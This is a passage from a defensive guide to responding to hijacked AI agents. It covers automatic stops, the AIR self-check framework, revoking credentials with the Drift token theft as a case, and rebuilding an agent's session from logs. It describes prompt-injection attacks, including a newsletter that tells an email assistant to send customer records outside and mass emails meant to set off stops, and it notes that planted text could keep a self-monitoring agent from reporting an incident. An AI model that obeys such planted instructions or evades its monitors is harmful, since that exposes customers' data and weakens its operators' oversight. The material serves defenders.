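4. If you do not know whether the harm is reversible, assume that it is not.

AI Investigations suggests watching an active agent for 60 seconds if that is safe, because its behaviour is evidence. In the example, this would mean losing another 60 records, so it makes sense only for a session that can do no serious harm. Agents that control physical equipment need a separate rule because, according to the FBI, a restricted mode can be safer than a full stop for some industrial and safety systems.

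### Which stops to automate

Some harm will happen before a person can respond. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build infrastructure that automatically enforces their response policy. An automatic stop makes sense if its trigger rarely occurs without a hijack, a person would probably respond too late, and staff can easily undo it.

The amount of work lost to false alarms depends mainly on how much each alert stops. In the earlier worked example, a rule that required two overlapping signals raised about seven false alarms for each hijack caught. If each false alarm stops one employee's session for five minutes, about 35 minutes of work are lost per hijack caught. If each one disables the assistant for all 500 employees for five minutes, the loss is about 290 hours. With only one hijack a day, the same rule would raise about 70 false alarms per hijack caught. Stopping single sessions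 would then lose nearly six hours of work per hijack caught, which is still reasonable if a hijack could expose the customer database.

Automatic actions should therefore start with the affected session. The table suggests settings under the four enhancements that deal with automation and dynamic response.

| Condition | Automatic action | Enhancement | Who reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert | Open a ticket and save the context and tool calls | IR-4(1) | Nobody needs to |
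| Out-of-scope reads, then a message to a new destination | Hold the message for approval | IR-4(2) | Night analyst |
| An instruction in retrieved content, then a tool call that carries it out | Make the session read-only | IR-4(2) | Night analyst |
| An attempt to send customer records to an unapproved address | Block the message and suspend the session | IR-4(5) | Night analyst, after calling the owner |
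| Automatic restrictions on five sessions within ten minutes | Move everyone to a spare assistant with read-only tools and no memory | IR-4(9) | Business owner |

Saving evidence under IR-4(1) can be automatic for every alert because it doesn't interrupt anyone. Suspending a single session fits IR-4(5) only if the plan allows a limited response. A payment agent may justify a wider automatic stop than an email assistant because a completed payment can be impossible to recover.

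The FBI's guidance concerns attackers who use automated tools, but its advice on automatic protections applies here. It recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections and setting a time to review each one. The organisation should also decide which protections may lapse on their own and which must stay until someone confirms the risk has passed. To test a protection, the team checks that it took effect, that it notified someone and that the named person could reverse it. For the assistant, a hold on one message could lapse after the analyst reviews it, but a suspended session should never restart by itself.

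*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests controls that act without judging the agent's intentions, including a step limit, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval, and a breaker for repetitive loops. These could slow an attacker who is copying a whole database, but they would miss the attack on the contract-deadline email, which took only one extra call and almost no money.

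Hemingway also recommends controls that fail closed, meaning that the agent stops if it cannot confirm that it may continue. This prevents a hijacked agent from escaping the stop control by disconnecting from it. However, a fault in the stop control halts every agent that depends on it, so the control needs a backup and the continuity plan should cover its failure.

### How an attacker could trigger stops on purpose

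An automatic stop gives outsiders a new way to cause an outage. Suppose the assistant suspends any session that reads a suspicious instruction. Without hijacking anything, an attacker could email such an instruction to all 500 employees overnight, and every session would stop when it read the email for the 07:00 summary. The outage might be the goal, or it might push work onto a manual process with weaker checks. Staff might also turn the protection off after repeated false stops.

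The best defence is to isolate suspicious text and restrict a session only if the agent acts on that text. The attacker then has to fool the model as well as the detector. In *BrowseSafe++*, fixed attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. At that rate, the mass email would cause about 20 sessions to be restricted instead of 500, although an attacker who revised the text could increase that number. Twenty restricted sessions would still trigger the move to the spare assistant, but employees would keep receiving summaries.

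Some signals are easy for outsiders to trigger. Anyone can set off the "new destination" signal by writing to an employee for the first time and asking for a reply, so that signal alone should justify holding at most one message. An agent opening a decoy mailbox is a much harder signal to fake, because an outsider would have to influence the agent or steal its access.

Teams should also limit what the attacker learns. An automatic reply saying that security has suspended the assistant would show the attacker which wording triggered the stop. A neutral notice to the employee, with a phone number for the security team, reveals less. If automatic stops become unusually frequent, an analyst should look for a common sender or phrase before restoring sessions, because the same email could stop them again.

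### AIR, a response built into the agent

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into the agent's own working loop. A developer writes rules in plain language, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident, and a remedy that lists the steps to take if the incident has occurred. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code and checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others.

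After each tool call, the agent runs that tool's checks against the state of its environment and its recent context. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy through its own tools and ends the original task. It then writes a rule, called a guardrail, to block similar plans in future. In the file example, the guardrail blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into user folders.

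Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with OpenAI's GPT-5 on three kinds of agents, which wrote and ran code, handled objects in a simulated environment, or used a web browser. They gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks. The table counts only the tasks in which an incident happened.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Effective guardrail written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that were repairable | 535 (94%) |
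| Simulated environment | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

Without the written remedies, the browser agent had to work out its own response, and its success rate in repairing incidents fell from 98% to 77%. (The 98% is higher than the figure in the table because it counts only detected incidents.) The guardrails also reduced incidents over three runs of the same sample of tasks, from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 for the agent in the simulated environment. Because the tasks were the same each time, these results are weak evidence of how well the guardrails would work against unfamiliar attacks.

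AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 in the simulated environment and 35 in the browser. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to about 4%. The browser agent also completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, so many normal actions may never have occurred. The researchers report no equivalent test for the code agent.

The delays were moderate. Detecting an incident and completing the remedy took about 17 seconds on average for the code agent, 31 seconds in the simulated environment and 38 seconds in the browser. Writing a guardrail took another 36 to 94 seconds. The checks also made safe tasks 40% to 44% slower. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the delay with filters that need less computation or a small, fast model running alongside the agent.

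AIR has more serious limits as a defence against hijacks. It checks for an incident only after a tool call, so the first harmful action has already happened unless a guardrail blocks it. Of the code agent's 567 incidents, 445 were in categories the researchers considered impossible to repair, such as publishing a sensitive file. Many of the tests gave the agent risky instructions directly instead of hiding them in material from an outsider. The browser tests included phishing emails, but the study reports no attacks designed to defeat AIR itself.

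That last gap matters because the agent evaluates its own actions. Planted text that gets it to send customer records might also keep it from classifying that as an incident. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and they recommend passing uncertain cases to a person. AIR is more promising as an extra layer against mistakes and simple attacks than as the main control for stopping the agent, which should work without the agent's cooperation.

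Teams that adopt AIR should also rewrite some of its remedies. The example rule for phishing has the agent close the email and delete it from the inbox, which could destroy the planted text that investigators need. Moving the message to an isolated folder would contain it equally well. People should review model-written rules too, because some in the study required impossible steps, such as restoring a deleted file.

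### Shutdown policies in the October guidance

Practice 6 of the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is called "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance encourages AI companies to adopt shutdown policies, which set out when to take a model or test offline. The guidance also calls for executives to learn about the risks and then take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

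An organisation that runs a hijacked email assistant can use a written shutdown policy without adopting the same division of authority. Executives are well placed to decide whether a costly training project should resume. The analyst on duty can suspend a single session at 02:00 under the response plan, and should not need executive approval to do so. Switching off an agent that supports an essential service is closer to the situation the guidance addresses, and the policy should name a senior person to make that decision.

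According to Johnson, the guidance also warns against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model. This warning applies even more strongly to AIR, which relies on the agent itself.

### What carries over from CISA's alert on attackers' agents

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers attack tools in which AI agents automate parts of an intrusion. This threat differs from a hijacked session because the agents belong to the attacker, and the victim may have none. CISA reports numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It finds that the tools use familiar methods and exploit familiar weaknesses, but at greater speed and scale.

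CISA issued the alert on 30 November (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*) and emailed it to subscribers the next day. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, describes it as a call for faster containment and advance authorisation. In the alert itself, CISA tells organisations to designate authorised users who can perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, but sets no time limit.

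That recommendation also applies to a hijacked agent. For the email assistant, the first four rungs of the ladder could be preapproved for any single session. The tests should include the checks for surviving work, because an action can stop the process but leave a sub-agent running. CISA also advises teams to practise collecting evidence quickly, including copies of a machine's memory. A team that can do this in two minutes has less reason to choose between stopping a session and preserving its context.

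Other parts of the alert are less relevant. Patching systems and taking them off the internet make break-ins harder, but a planted email reaches the assistant through its normal inbox. CISA recommends watching for bursts of activity, which could reveal a hijacked agent copying records in bulk but not one that hides a single message. It also recommends response plans for the abuse of API permissions, the access that one program has to another. A hijacked agent abuses this kind of access, so an organisation can add the agent to those plans instead of writing a separate one.

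## Revoking the agent's tool credentials

A contained session can no longer act, but its credentials may still work for anyone who has a copy. A coding agent may have printed an access key while reading a configuration file, or a tampered tool may have received a token along with an ordinary call. The email assistant is safer if its gateway attaches the token, because the token then never enters the model's context. But responders can seldom prove that nobody copied a credential, so they should revoke every credential the session held.

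### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, also connected it to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data out of those Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025).

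Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the theft to the company's GitHub account, which the attackers entered between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. They sent their requests straight to Salesforce, so stopping every Drift conversation would not have stopped them.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) describes Google's investigation. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company and one of the victims, published its own timeline. These two accounts and Salesloft's notices show who revoked what.

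| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | Attackers export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | They use tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens between Drift and Salesforce |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables its Drift user account and revokes the client ID and secrets |
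| 28 August | Google revokes the Drift Email tokens and disables Drift's connection to Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, having replaced its central client keys to invalidate the affected OAuth tokens |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

The 20 August revocation covered only the Salesforce connection. Salesloft told customers without that connection that the issue did not affect them, and the Drift Email tokens apparently kept working for another eight days. The only misuse of those tokens that Google reports was on 9 August, so the delay may have done no further harm. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

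In its 20 August notice, Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Reconnecting creates new tokens. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so some customers may have put new tokens into an environment the attackers could still enter. Salesloft saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity at the time. Even so, responders should secure the credential store before they put new credentials in it.

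### Credential types

How fast a revocation works depends on the type of credential and on the service that accepts it.

| Credential | How to revoke it | When it stops working | What commonly survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth refresh token | Revoke the token or the user's whole grant at the server that issued it | Almost at once | Access tokens already obtained with it |
| OAuth access token that the service looks up | Revoke it at the issuing server | At the next lookup | The refresh token, unless the server cancels that too |
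| Self-contained access token | Block the user or the application at the service | At expiry, unless the service checks for revocation | The token itself |
| API key | Delete it at the service that issued it | After seconds or minutes | Keys and accounts that a thief created with it |
| Cloud role session | Deny all sessions issued before a set time | After seconds or minutes | Long-term keys, and the ability to start a new session |
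| SSH key | Remove the public key from every machine that accepts it | At the next login | Open connections, and keys that an attacker added |
| Permission a user delegated | Remove the grant in the user's account or the administrator's console | At once for new tokens, later for some existing ones | Forwarding rules, shared links and other users' grants |
| Token held by a tool server | Revoke it at the service the tool server connects to | Depends on the type of token | The server's other tokens |
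| Secret the agent read | Find it in the text, then revoke it at the service it opens | Depends on the type of secret | Secrets that the search missed |

### OAuth tokens

The email assistant renews its one-hour access token with a refresh token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how an application cancels either token. The application sends the token to the authorization server that issued it. The server checks that the token belongs to that application and then invalidates it.

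The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When a refresh token is revoked, a server that supports both should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant, but it may leave the refresh token active when an access token is revoked. Responders who revoke only the access token may therefore leave a thief able to get another one. Many applications also need their own client secret to use a refresh token. If the thief may have that secret too, responders should replace it, as Salesloft did with its client keys.

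A revocation request under RFC 7009 must include the token itself, which a team that rightly keeps tokens out of its logs may not have during an incident. Administrators can usually cancel the user's grant without knowing the token, and the response plan should describe how. RFC 7009 is designed mainly to clean up abandoned tokens and notes that it is not generally meant as a defence against theft.

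A self-contained token is harder to revoke. It carries the user's identity, permissions and expiry time under a digital signature, so the mail server can verify it without contacting the authorization server. This makes calls fast, but the mail server gets no notice when the token is revoked, and in 2013 the authorization server had no standard way to send one. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as an alternative, which limit how long a revocation can take to have effect.

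### Telling services about a revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a query that a service, such as the mail server, can send to the authorization server to check whether a token is active. If the mail server sends this query before every call, a revoked token fails on its next use. However, each call then requires an extra request, and the assistant stops working if the authorization server is down. Services can cache the responses to reduce the load, but a mail server that caches them for five minutes may accept a revoked token for that long.

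The authorization server can also send revocation notices itself. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this purpose. One type, "session revoked", can identify a single session or describe a group, such as all of one user's sessions on one device. It can include the time of the revocation, which helps responders measure the delay. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so it can be used for agents.

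CAEP works only between services that have agreed to exchange these messages. The OpenID Foundation has approved it as a final specification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. But a product can comply with the Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) without supporting every use case, so a buyer should ask whether it supports "session revoked". Another message type, "credential change", lists passwords, certificates and several kinds of login device, but not API keys or OAuth tokens, so two services must agree on a name for those before using it for them.

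### Cloud role sessions

An agent running in the cloud often works under a role, a set of permissions it takes on for a limited time. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), taking on a role produces temporary credentials. These last one hour by default, and customers can extend them to up to 12 hours.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke these credentials before they expire. AWS does, however, check their permissions at every request, so an administrator can make them useless. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains the method. A button in the console attaches a rule to the role that denies every action if the credentials are older than a given time. The key part of the rule looks like this:

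`"DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T02:35:30Z"}`

If an analyst revokes a role's active sessions at 02:35, AWS sets the rule's cutoff about 30 seconds later to catch sessions that start while the rule is spreading through its systems. Anyone who assumes the role after the cutoff gets working credentials, including a thief who can still request it. Responders should therefore block the thief's access to the role before revoking sessions, for example by revoking the key the thief uses to request it. The rule does not affect long-term keys.

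The button also cuts off everyone else using the role, and they may lose unsaved work. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes how to deny a single session instead, by its session name or by a "source identity" recorded when it began, which is one practical benefit of giving each agent session its own identity. The source identity is more reliable because it stays the same if the session takes on a second role, while the session name can change. AWS warns that permission changes may take a few minutes to take effect.

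The rule has to deny access explicitly. If an administrator only removes the role's permissions, a separate policy on a storage folder may still let the session in. Deactivating a key can also leave sessions active. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* reports attackers who used a stolen key to create a federated session, a temporary login that kept working after responders deactivated the key. CrowdStrike recommends attaching a deny-all rule to the affected user.

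### API keys and SSH keys

A deleted API key may keep working because a large service can take time to propagate the deletion to all its servers. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) measured this delay for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, the researchers deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, even though Google's console displayed a message that a deleted key could no longer be used.

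Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working about a minute after deletion, and its service account keys after about five seconds. Google at first declined to fix the longer delay but reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so that delay may have shortened since. Leon cites earlier research in which a deleted AWS key kept working for only four seconds, but that was long enough to create new credentials. Responders should therefore list any keys and accounts created shortly before or after they delete a key.

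SSH keys let an agent log in to other machines and run commands. Each machine keeps its own list of the public keys it accepts, so responders have to remove the agent's key from every list. The machine checks the list only at login, so a connection that is already open continues until someone closes it. An attacker who has logged in may have added another key, so responders should compare each list with an approved copy. Organisations that use SSH certificates must send every machine an updated revocation list or wait for the certificate to expire.

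### Delegated permissions and tool servers

An employee usually gives an agent access to a mailbox by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen. Resetting the employee's password may leave that permission in place. In *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook*, Nakash (2026), a co-founder of the security vendor Reco, recommends revoking the credential or grant first because this is usually the fastest and most precise option. If that fails, responders can disable the integration for everyone and, if necessary, suspend the account the agent works under. Nakash also warns that cached sessions can survive an incomplete revocation.

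A compromised integration may hold a separate grant from each employee who approved it. If 40 employees approved it, revoking one grant leaves 39 active. Responders should search the administrator's console for the integration by name and revoke all of its grants.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server typically sits between the agent and a service such as the customer database, and each side may use separate credentials. Revoking the agent's access to the MCP server stops the agent but leaves the server's own database key working. If an attacker has tampered with the server, responders must treat every credential stored on it as stolen, including those it uses for other agents. The Drift case was similar because a supplier held the tokens for hundreds of customers.

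Some of these keys are easy to find. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them were valid. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, partly blames setup guides that tell users to put keys directly in those files.

### Secrets the agent only read

A session can expose credentials that nobody gave the agent. If the agent read a support ticket in which a customer had pasted a password, the attacker could have that password too. It does not appear in the credential inventory, so responders have to search the text the session received.

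Larsen and colleagues found that the Drift attackers searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 17 August, the attackers copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare then built tools to scan that text for known key formats and for strings random enough to be secrets, and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced all of them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the theft, and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

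Responders should start the search for exposed secrets with the tool results in the session's log. Free scanners such as TruffleHog can find keys in many common formats, but they can easily miss an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence. If the log does not show which records the session opened, responders should search everything the session could access. When a secret belongs to a customer or another company, the owner may be the only one who can revoke it, so responders need to tell the owner quickly.

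### Calculating residual exposure

To calculate residual exposure, responders take the earlier of each credential's expiry and the moment the service refuses it, then subtract the moment of containment. The largest result is the figure for the session:

R = max [ min(E, S) − C ]

E is the time a credential expires, S is the time the service begins to refuse it everywhere, and C is the time of containment. A negative result counts as zero.

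Suppose the assistant's mail token lasts 60 minutes and the authorization server issued it 10 minutes before containment. If the mail server does not check for revocation, it will accept the token for the remaining 50 minutes. If it does check, and the administrators revoke the token five minutes after containment, the exposure lasts five minutes.

The next table applies the formula to a whole session, with containment at 02:31. It assumes that the mail server does not check for revocation and that a thief has copied the refresh token.

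| Credential | Expires | Service refuses it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token issued at 02:21 | 03:21 | At expiry | 50 minutes |
| Refresh token | In about 90 days | 02:40 | 9 minutes |
| Access token the thief obtains at 02:39 | 03:39 | At expiry | 68 minutes |
| Customer database key | Never | 04:01 | 90 minutes |

The residual exposure is 90 minutes because nobody could reach the database team until nearly four in the morning. If the team had had a night telephone number, it might have revoked the key by 02:41, and the total would have fallen to 68 minutes.

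Those 68 minutes come from an access token that did not exist when the analyst contained the session. This token is easy to overlook because the refresh token itself was exposed for only nine minutes. Even if the administrators had revoked the refresh token at the moment of containment, the thief could have obtained a one-hour access token just before, so the worst-case exposure would still have been about an hour. Reducing the access token's lifetime to ten minutes would cut that to about ten minutes.

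The formula measures how long an attacker could use a credential, not how much harm they could do with it. Five minutes with a key to the payment system can be worse than a day with a token that only reads a calendar, so the incident record should list what each credential could access alongside its exposure. If a credential never expires and nobody has revoked it, it is still exposed, and responders should not close the incident.

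### The order of work

Several people can revoke credentials at the same time. When there is only one analyst, this order prevents a thief from undoing the work and deals with the greatest harm early:

1. Save a list of the session's grants, permissions and connected accounts, since the console may not show them afterwards. Skip this if the attacker is still doing damage.
2. Revoke any credential that someone is using from outside the session. A thief is certainly active there.
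3. Revoke everything that can create more credentials, such as refresh tokens, the scheduler account and keys that can request a role. If these remain, the thief can replace whatever else the analyst revokes.
4. Revoke the remaining long-lived credentials, beginning with those that could do irreversible harm. For the email assistant, the customer database key comes before the key for the model supplier, because nobody can retrieve leaked customer records.
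5. Deal with access tokens that will soon expire. If the service does not check for revocation, block the user or application there.
6. Search what the session read for secrets, and revoke those too. This takes longest, so a second person should start it immediately if one is available.
7. Look for the same integration, key or tool server elsewhere in the organisation.
8. Test every credential, and record when each one stopped working.

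Responders should not give the agent new credentials at this stage, because planted text may still be in its memory. Revoking credentials does not recover data that has already left the system. Cloudflare last saw the attacker on 17 August, three days before anyone revoked a token.

### Replacing a shared key without an outage

Teams are most tempted to leave shared keys unrevoked. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. These vendor figures cover leaked secrets in general, including some whose owners may never have heard of the leak, so they do not measure how quickly organisations act after a known hijack.

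GitGuardian's explanation is plausible all the same. In an article for The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), the company describes security engineers who can see that a key is dangerous but not which services depend on it. It recommends revoking the old key last, after every program has moved to a new one. The customer database key, which the reminder agent also uses, could change in this way:

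1. Create a new key for the reminder agent alone, so that the two agents no longer share one.
2. Store it in the organisation's password vault and switch the reminder agent to it.
3. Confirm in the database log that the reminder agent is using the new key.
4. Watch for any further use of the old one. It comes either from a program that nobody listed or from a thief.
5. Deactivate the old key, check that nothing important has failed, and then delete it.

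The database has to accept two keys at once. According to the security company Tenable, AWS allows each user two long-term access keys and lets administrators deactivate a key before deleting it. Deactivation is useful because it is reversible, but reactivating a stolen key lets the thief back in. If the database accepts only one password per account, the team can create a second account for the reminder agent.

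This method leaves the old key working throughout the change. That is acceptable for a key that has sat unnoticed in a code repository, but not for one that an attacker may be using. Nakash recommends immediate revocation when an agent is exposing sensitive data or making privileged changes, and allows a delay only as a recorded decision with a time limit. After a hijack, the team should therefore revoke the key first unless stopping the reminder agent would do more harm than the attacker could. If the team must wait, it can limit the old key to the reminder agent's network address and set a deadline, such as 30 minutes.

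### Proving that the old credential is dead

A success code is weak evidence that the agent's token was revoked. Under RFC 7009, the server returns the same code for a token it has revoked and for one that was never valid, so an analyst who pastes in the wrong string will see no error. A 503 code means the token still exists and the analyst must try again.

To test whether a credential has been revoked, the analyst should use it for a harmless request that it previously allowed, such as reading a dummy customer record, and send the same request with a valid credential at the same time. If the old one fails and the valid one succeeds, a network fault or a missing record cannot explain the refusal. If a refresh token still works, testing it creates a new access token, which then needs revoking as well. The old credentials should stay in a sealed store until the tests are over.

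At a large service, one refused request may not be enough to show that a key is dead. A minute after deletion, 79% of Leon's requests succeeded in one trial but only 5% in another. At 5%, a single test would be refused 95 times out of 100 even though the key still worked. If the requests were independent, it would take 59 refusals in a row to bring the chance of missing a working key below 5%. Requests from one place may keep reaching the same servers, so the tests should also come from different regions. In one trial, the success rate in the first minute was 82% from the eastern United States and 32% from Southeast Asia. Leon recommends assuming that this type of key works for 30 minutes after deletion and monitoring its use throughout.

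Responders should also check the service's own log for any successful request after the revocation. This is the only check available if nobody has a copy of the credential. Google's console groups requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label, so a refused request under that label may come from the attacker or from a forgotten program using another deleted key.

### The controls that cover revocation

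Other SP 800-53 controls besides IR-4 are relevant to revocation. AC-2 (Account Management) requires organisations to disable and remove accounts according to their own policy, and applies to the service accounts that agents use. AC-12 (Session Termination) requires a system to end user sessions automatically under conditions the organisation sets, which may include certain kinds of incident. AC-12 is not enough by itself, because ending a login session does not necessarily cancel the tokens issued during it.

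IA-5 (Authenticator Management) is the closest control for revoking the agent's tool credentials. It requires procedures for handling compromised authenticators and for revoking them, and lets the organisation decide which events require authenticators to be changed. The organisation should state that its procedure also covers OAuth access tokens, because they prove permission rather than identity, which is what authenticators such as passwords and keys prove.

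AC-2 and IA-5 are in every NIST baseline, and AC-12 is in the moderate and high ones, but none sets a limit on residual exposure. An organisation could choose 15 minutes for the email assistant. To meet that limit, it would need a night contact for every team that controls a credential. It would also need either revocation checks at the mail server or access tokens that last no more than ten minutes, with the refresh token revoked within five. It could not use any API key that takes 23 minutes to stop working after revocation.

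## Investigating what the session did and why

After containing the session and revoking its credentials, responders can investigate what the session did, what it could have done, and what caused its actions. The session's actions determine what the owners of the mail server and customer database have to repair. The access it had determines whose data the organisation must treat as possibly exposed. The cause determines what responders have to remove before returning the agent to service. Finding the planted email does not show whether the agent also copied customer records, so responders still have to check for that.

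### Evidence in the order it disappears

Some evidence lasts minutes and some lasts years, so responders should collect the most fragile items first.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | What it proves | Who holds it | How to preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live context | Until the session ends or the scaffolding shortens it | What the model had in front of it when it acted | Operator of the scaffolding | Export the full text before anyone sends another message |
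| Process memory | Until the process or machine stops | Which keys, connections and unsaved text the program held | Whoever runs the machine | Pause the machine and take a snapshot |
| Local files | Until a clean-up job runs or the container closes | What the agent downloaded, wrote or ran | Whoever runs the machine | Copy the whole disk and open the copy read-only |
| Model supplier's logs | Days or weeks, or never kept, depending on the contract | What text the model received and returned, and which version ran | Model supplier | Send a written request to suspend deletion |
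| Tool-side logs | Weeks to a year or more | Which actions the connected systems carried out | Owner of each system | Export the records with their original times and numbers |
| Changes in other systems | Until someone reverses or overwrites them | That an action took effect and still does | Owner of each system | Copy the changed item and its history before repairing it |

The evidence in the last row can disappear within minutes if well-meaning staff undo a change. If a mail administrator deletes a forwarding rule before anyone copies it, the attacker's address and the time the rule was created may be lost too. Single-use containers are good for security, but the platform usually deletes their local files when the session ends, so the scaffolding should copy those files out first.

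The supplier's logs matter most when the organisation's own record of the context has gaps. When requesting them, the organisation should identify the account, the time range and the individual calls to the model. It should also ask the supplier to suspend deletion immediately, since the two sides can later settle who may see the records.

The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists two kinds of tool-side log that are easy to forget for cloud agents. The access log of a secrets manager, which stores keys and passwords, can show an agent fetching keys it does not normally use. The write logs of storage folders and databases can show the agent copying or altering data.

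Responders also have to be able to prove that nobody changed the evidence after they collected it. They usually do this with a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes even slightly. The responder exports the file, runs a command such as `sha256sum` on it, and enters the hash in the incident record with the source, the time in UTC and their own name. The responder then stores the original where nobody can overwrite it, and investigators work on copies.

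A hash cannot show that a file was accurate when it was hashed. If the agent could edit a log on its own machine, that log remains doubtful however carefully someone preserves it. The responder should also record how far each system's clock differs from a reference clock, since investigators will need this to put events in order.

### The controls behind the evidence

IR-4(12) covers examining the planted text, memory entries and altered tools, and IR-4(13) covers comparing the agent's actions with its task. IR-4 itself requires analysis but does not specify what to analyse.

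The audit (AU) controls supply the records. AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. AU-8 governs timestamps, AU-9 protects records from alteration, and AU-11 sets how long to keep them. These four are in every baseline. AU-6(3), in the moderate and high baselines, requires organisations to correlate records from different stores. AU-12(1), only in the high baseline, requires a single audit trail whose times agree within a tolerance the organisation chooses.

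A log can satisfy AU-3 without containing any of the text the model read, and investigators cannot use such a log to establish why the agent acted. AU-3(1), which is in the moderate and high baselines, lets an organisation specify additional information for its audit records. The organisation can specify the session's identifier and a reference to the stored text behind each call.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers evidence in Practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". This practice and the one on shutting down unwanted activity are both in the Respond stage. The agencies intend organisations to apply all ten practices throughout an incident, so the numbering does not indicate whether to capture evidence before stopping a session.

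### Rebuilding the session

The most reliable account starts with the connected systems, because the agent normally cannot edit their logs. The May guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners follows the same principle. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises it, the agencies recommend independent monitoring that can check an agent's reports against system logs. An investigator can proceed as follows:

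1. Collect the tool-side records for every credential the session held, from the start of the session until the last credential stopped working.
2. Put them in one timeline in UTC. Correct for clock differences, but keep the original times in a separate column.
3. Match each record to a call in the session's transcript, using request identifiers where they exist. Mark every record that appears on only one side.
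4. Write down what the user asked for and what the system instructions allowed. Read forward to the first action that neither of them explains.
5. Read backwards from that action through everything the model had received. Look for text that requests the action or shares a detail with it, such as an address or file name.
6. Read forward again from the point where the model received that text, and look for other effects, including changes to memory. Then search other sessions for the same text.

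The unmatched records are often the most useful. A mail server record with no matching call in the transcript may mean that someone used a stolen credential or that the session's log has a gap. If a call in the transcript has no mail server record, the call may have failed, the gateway may have blocked it, or the transcript entry may be false.

In this invented example, an employee has asked the email assistant to summarise the day's unread mail.

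| Line | Time (UTC) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Gateway | Employee requests a summary of today's unread mail |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Mail server | Assistant lists two unread messages |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Mail server | Assistant opens message 5120, a newsletter |
| 4 | 09:14:12 | Mail server | Assistant opens message 5121, from a colleague |
| 5 | 09:14:16 | Customer database | Assistant reads 40 customer records |
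| 6 | 09:14:21 | Mail server | Assistant sends an attachment to an outside address |

All the calls also appear in the transcript, so the agent made them itself. Lines 2 to 4 are part of summarising mail. Line 5 is the first departure from that task, because nothing in the request required customer records.

The model had just read message 5121, which is only a question about a meeting. The newsletter before it contains an instruction for assistants to send a customer list to the outside address in line 6. An investigator who checked only message 5121 might have concluded that the agent had acted on its own.

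If the database's clock in this example were eight seconds slow, its log would put line 5 at 09:14:08, before the assistant opened the newsletter. An investigator who did not correct the time could wrongly rule out the newsletter.

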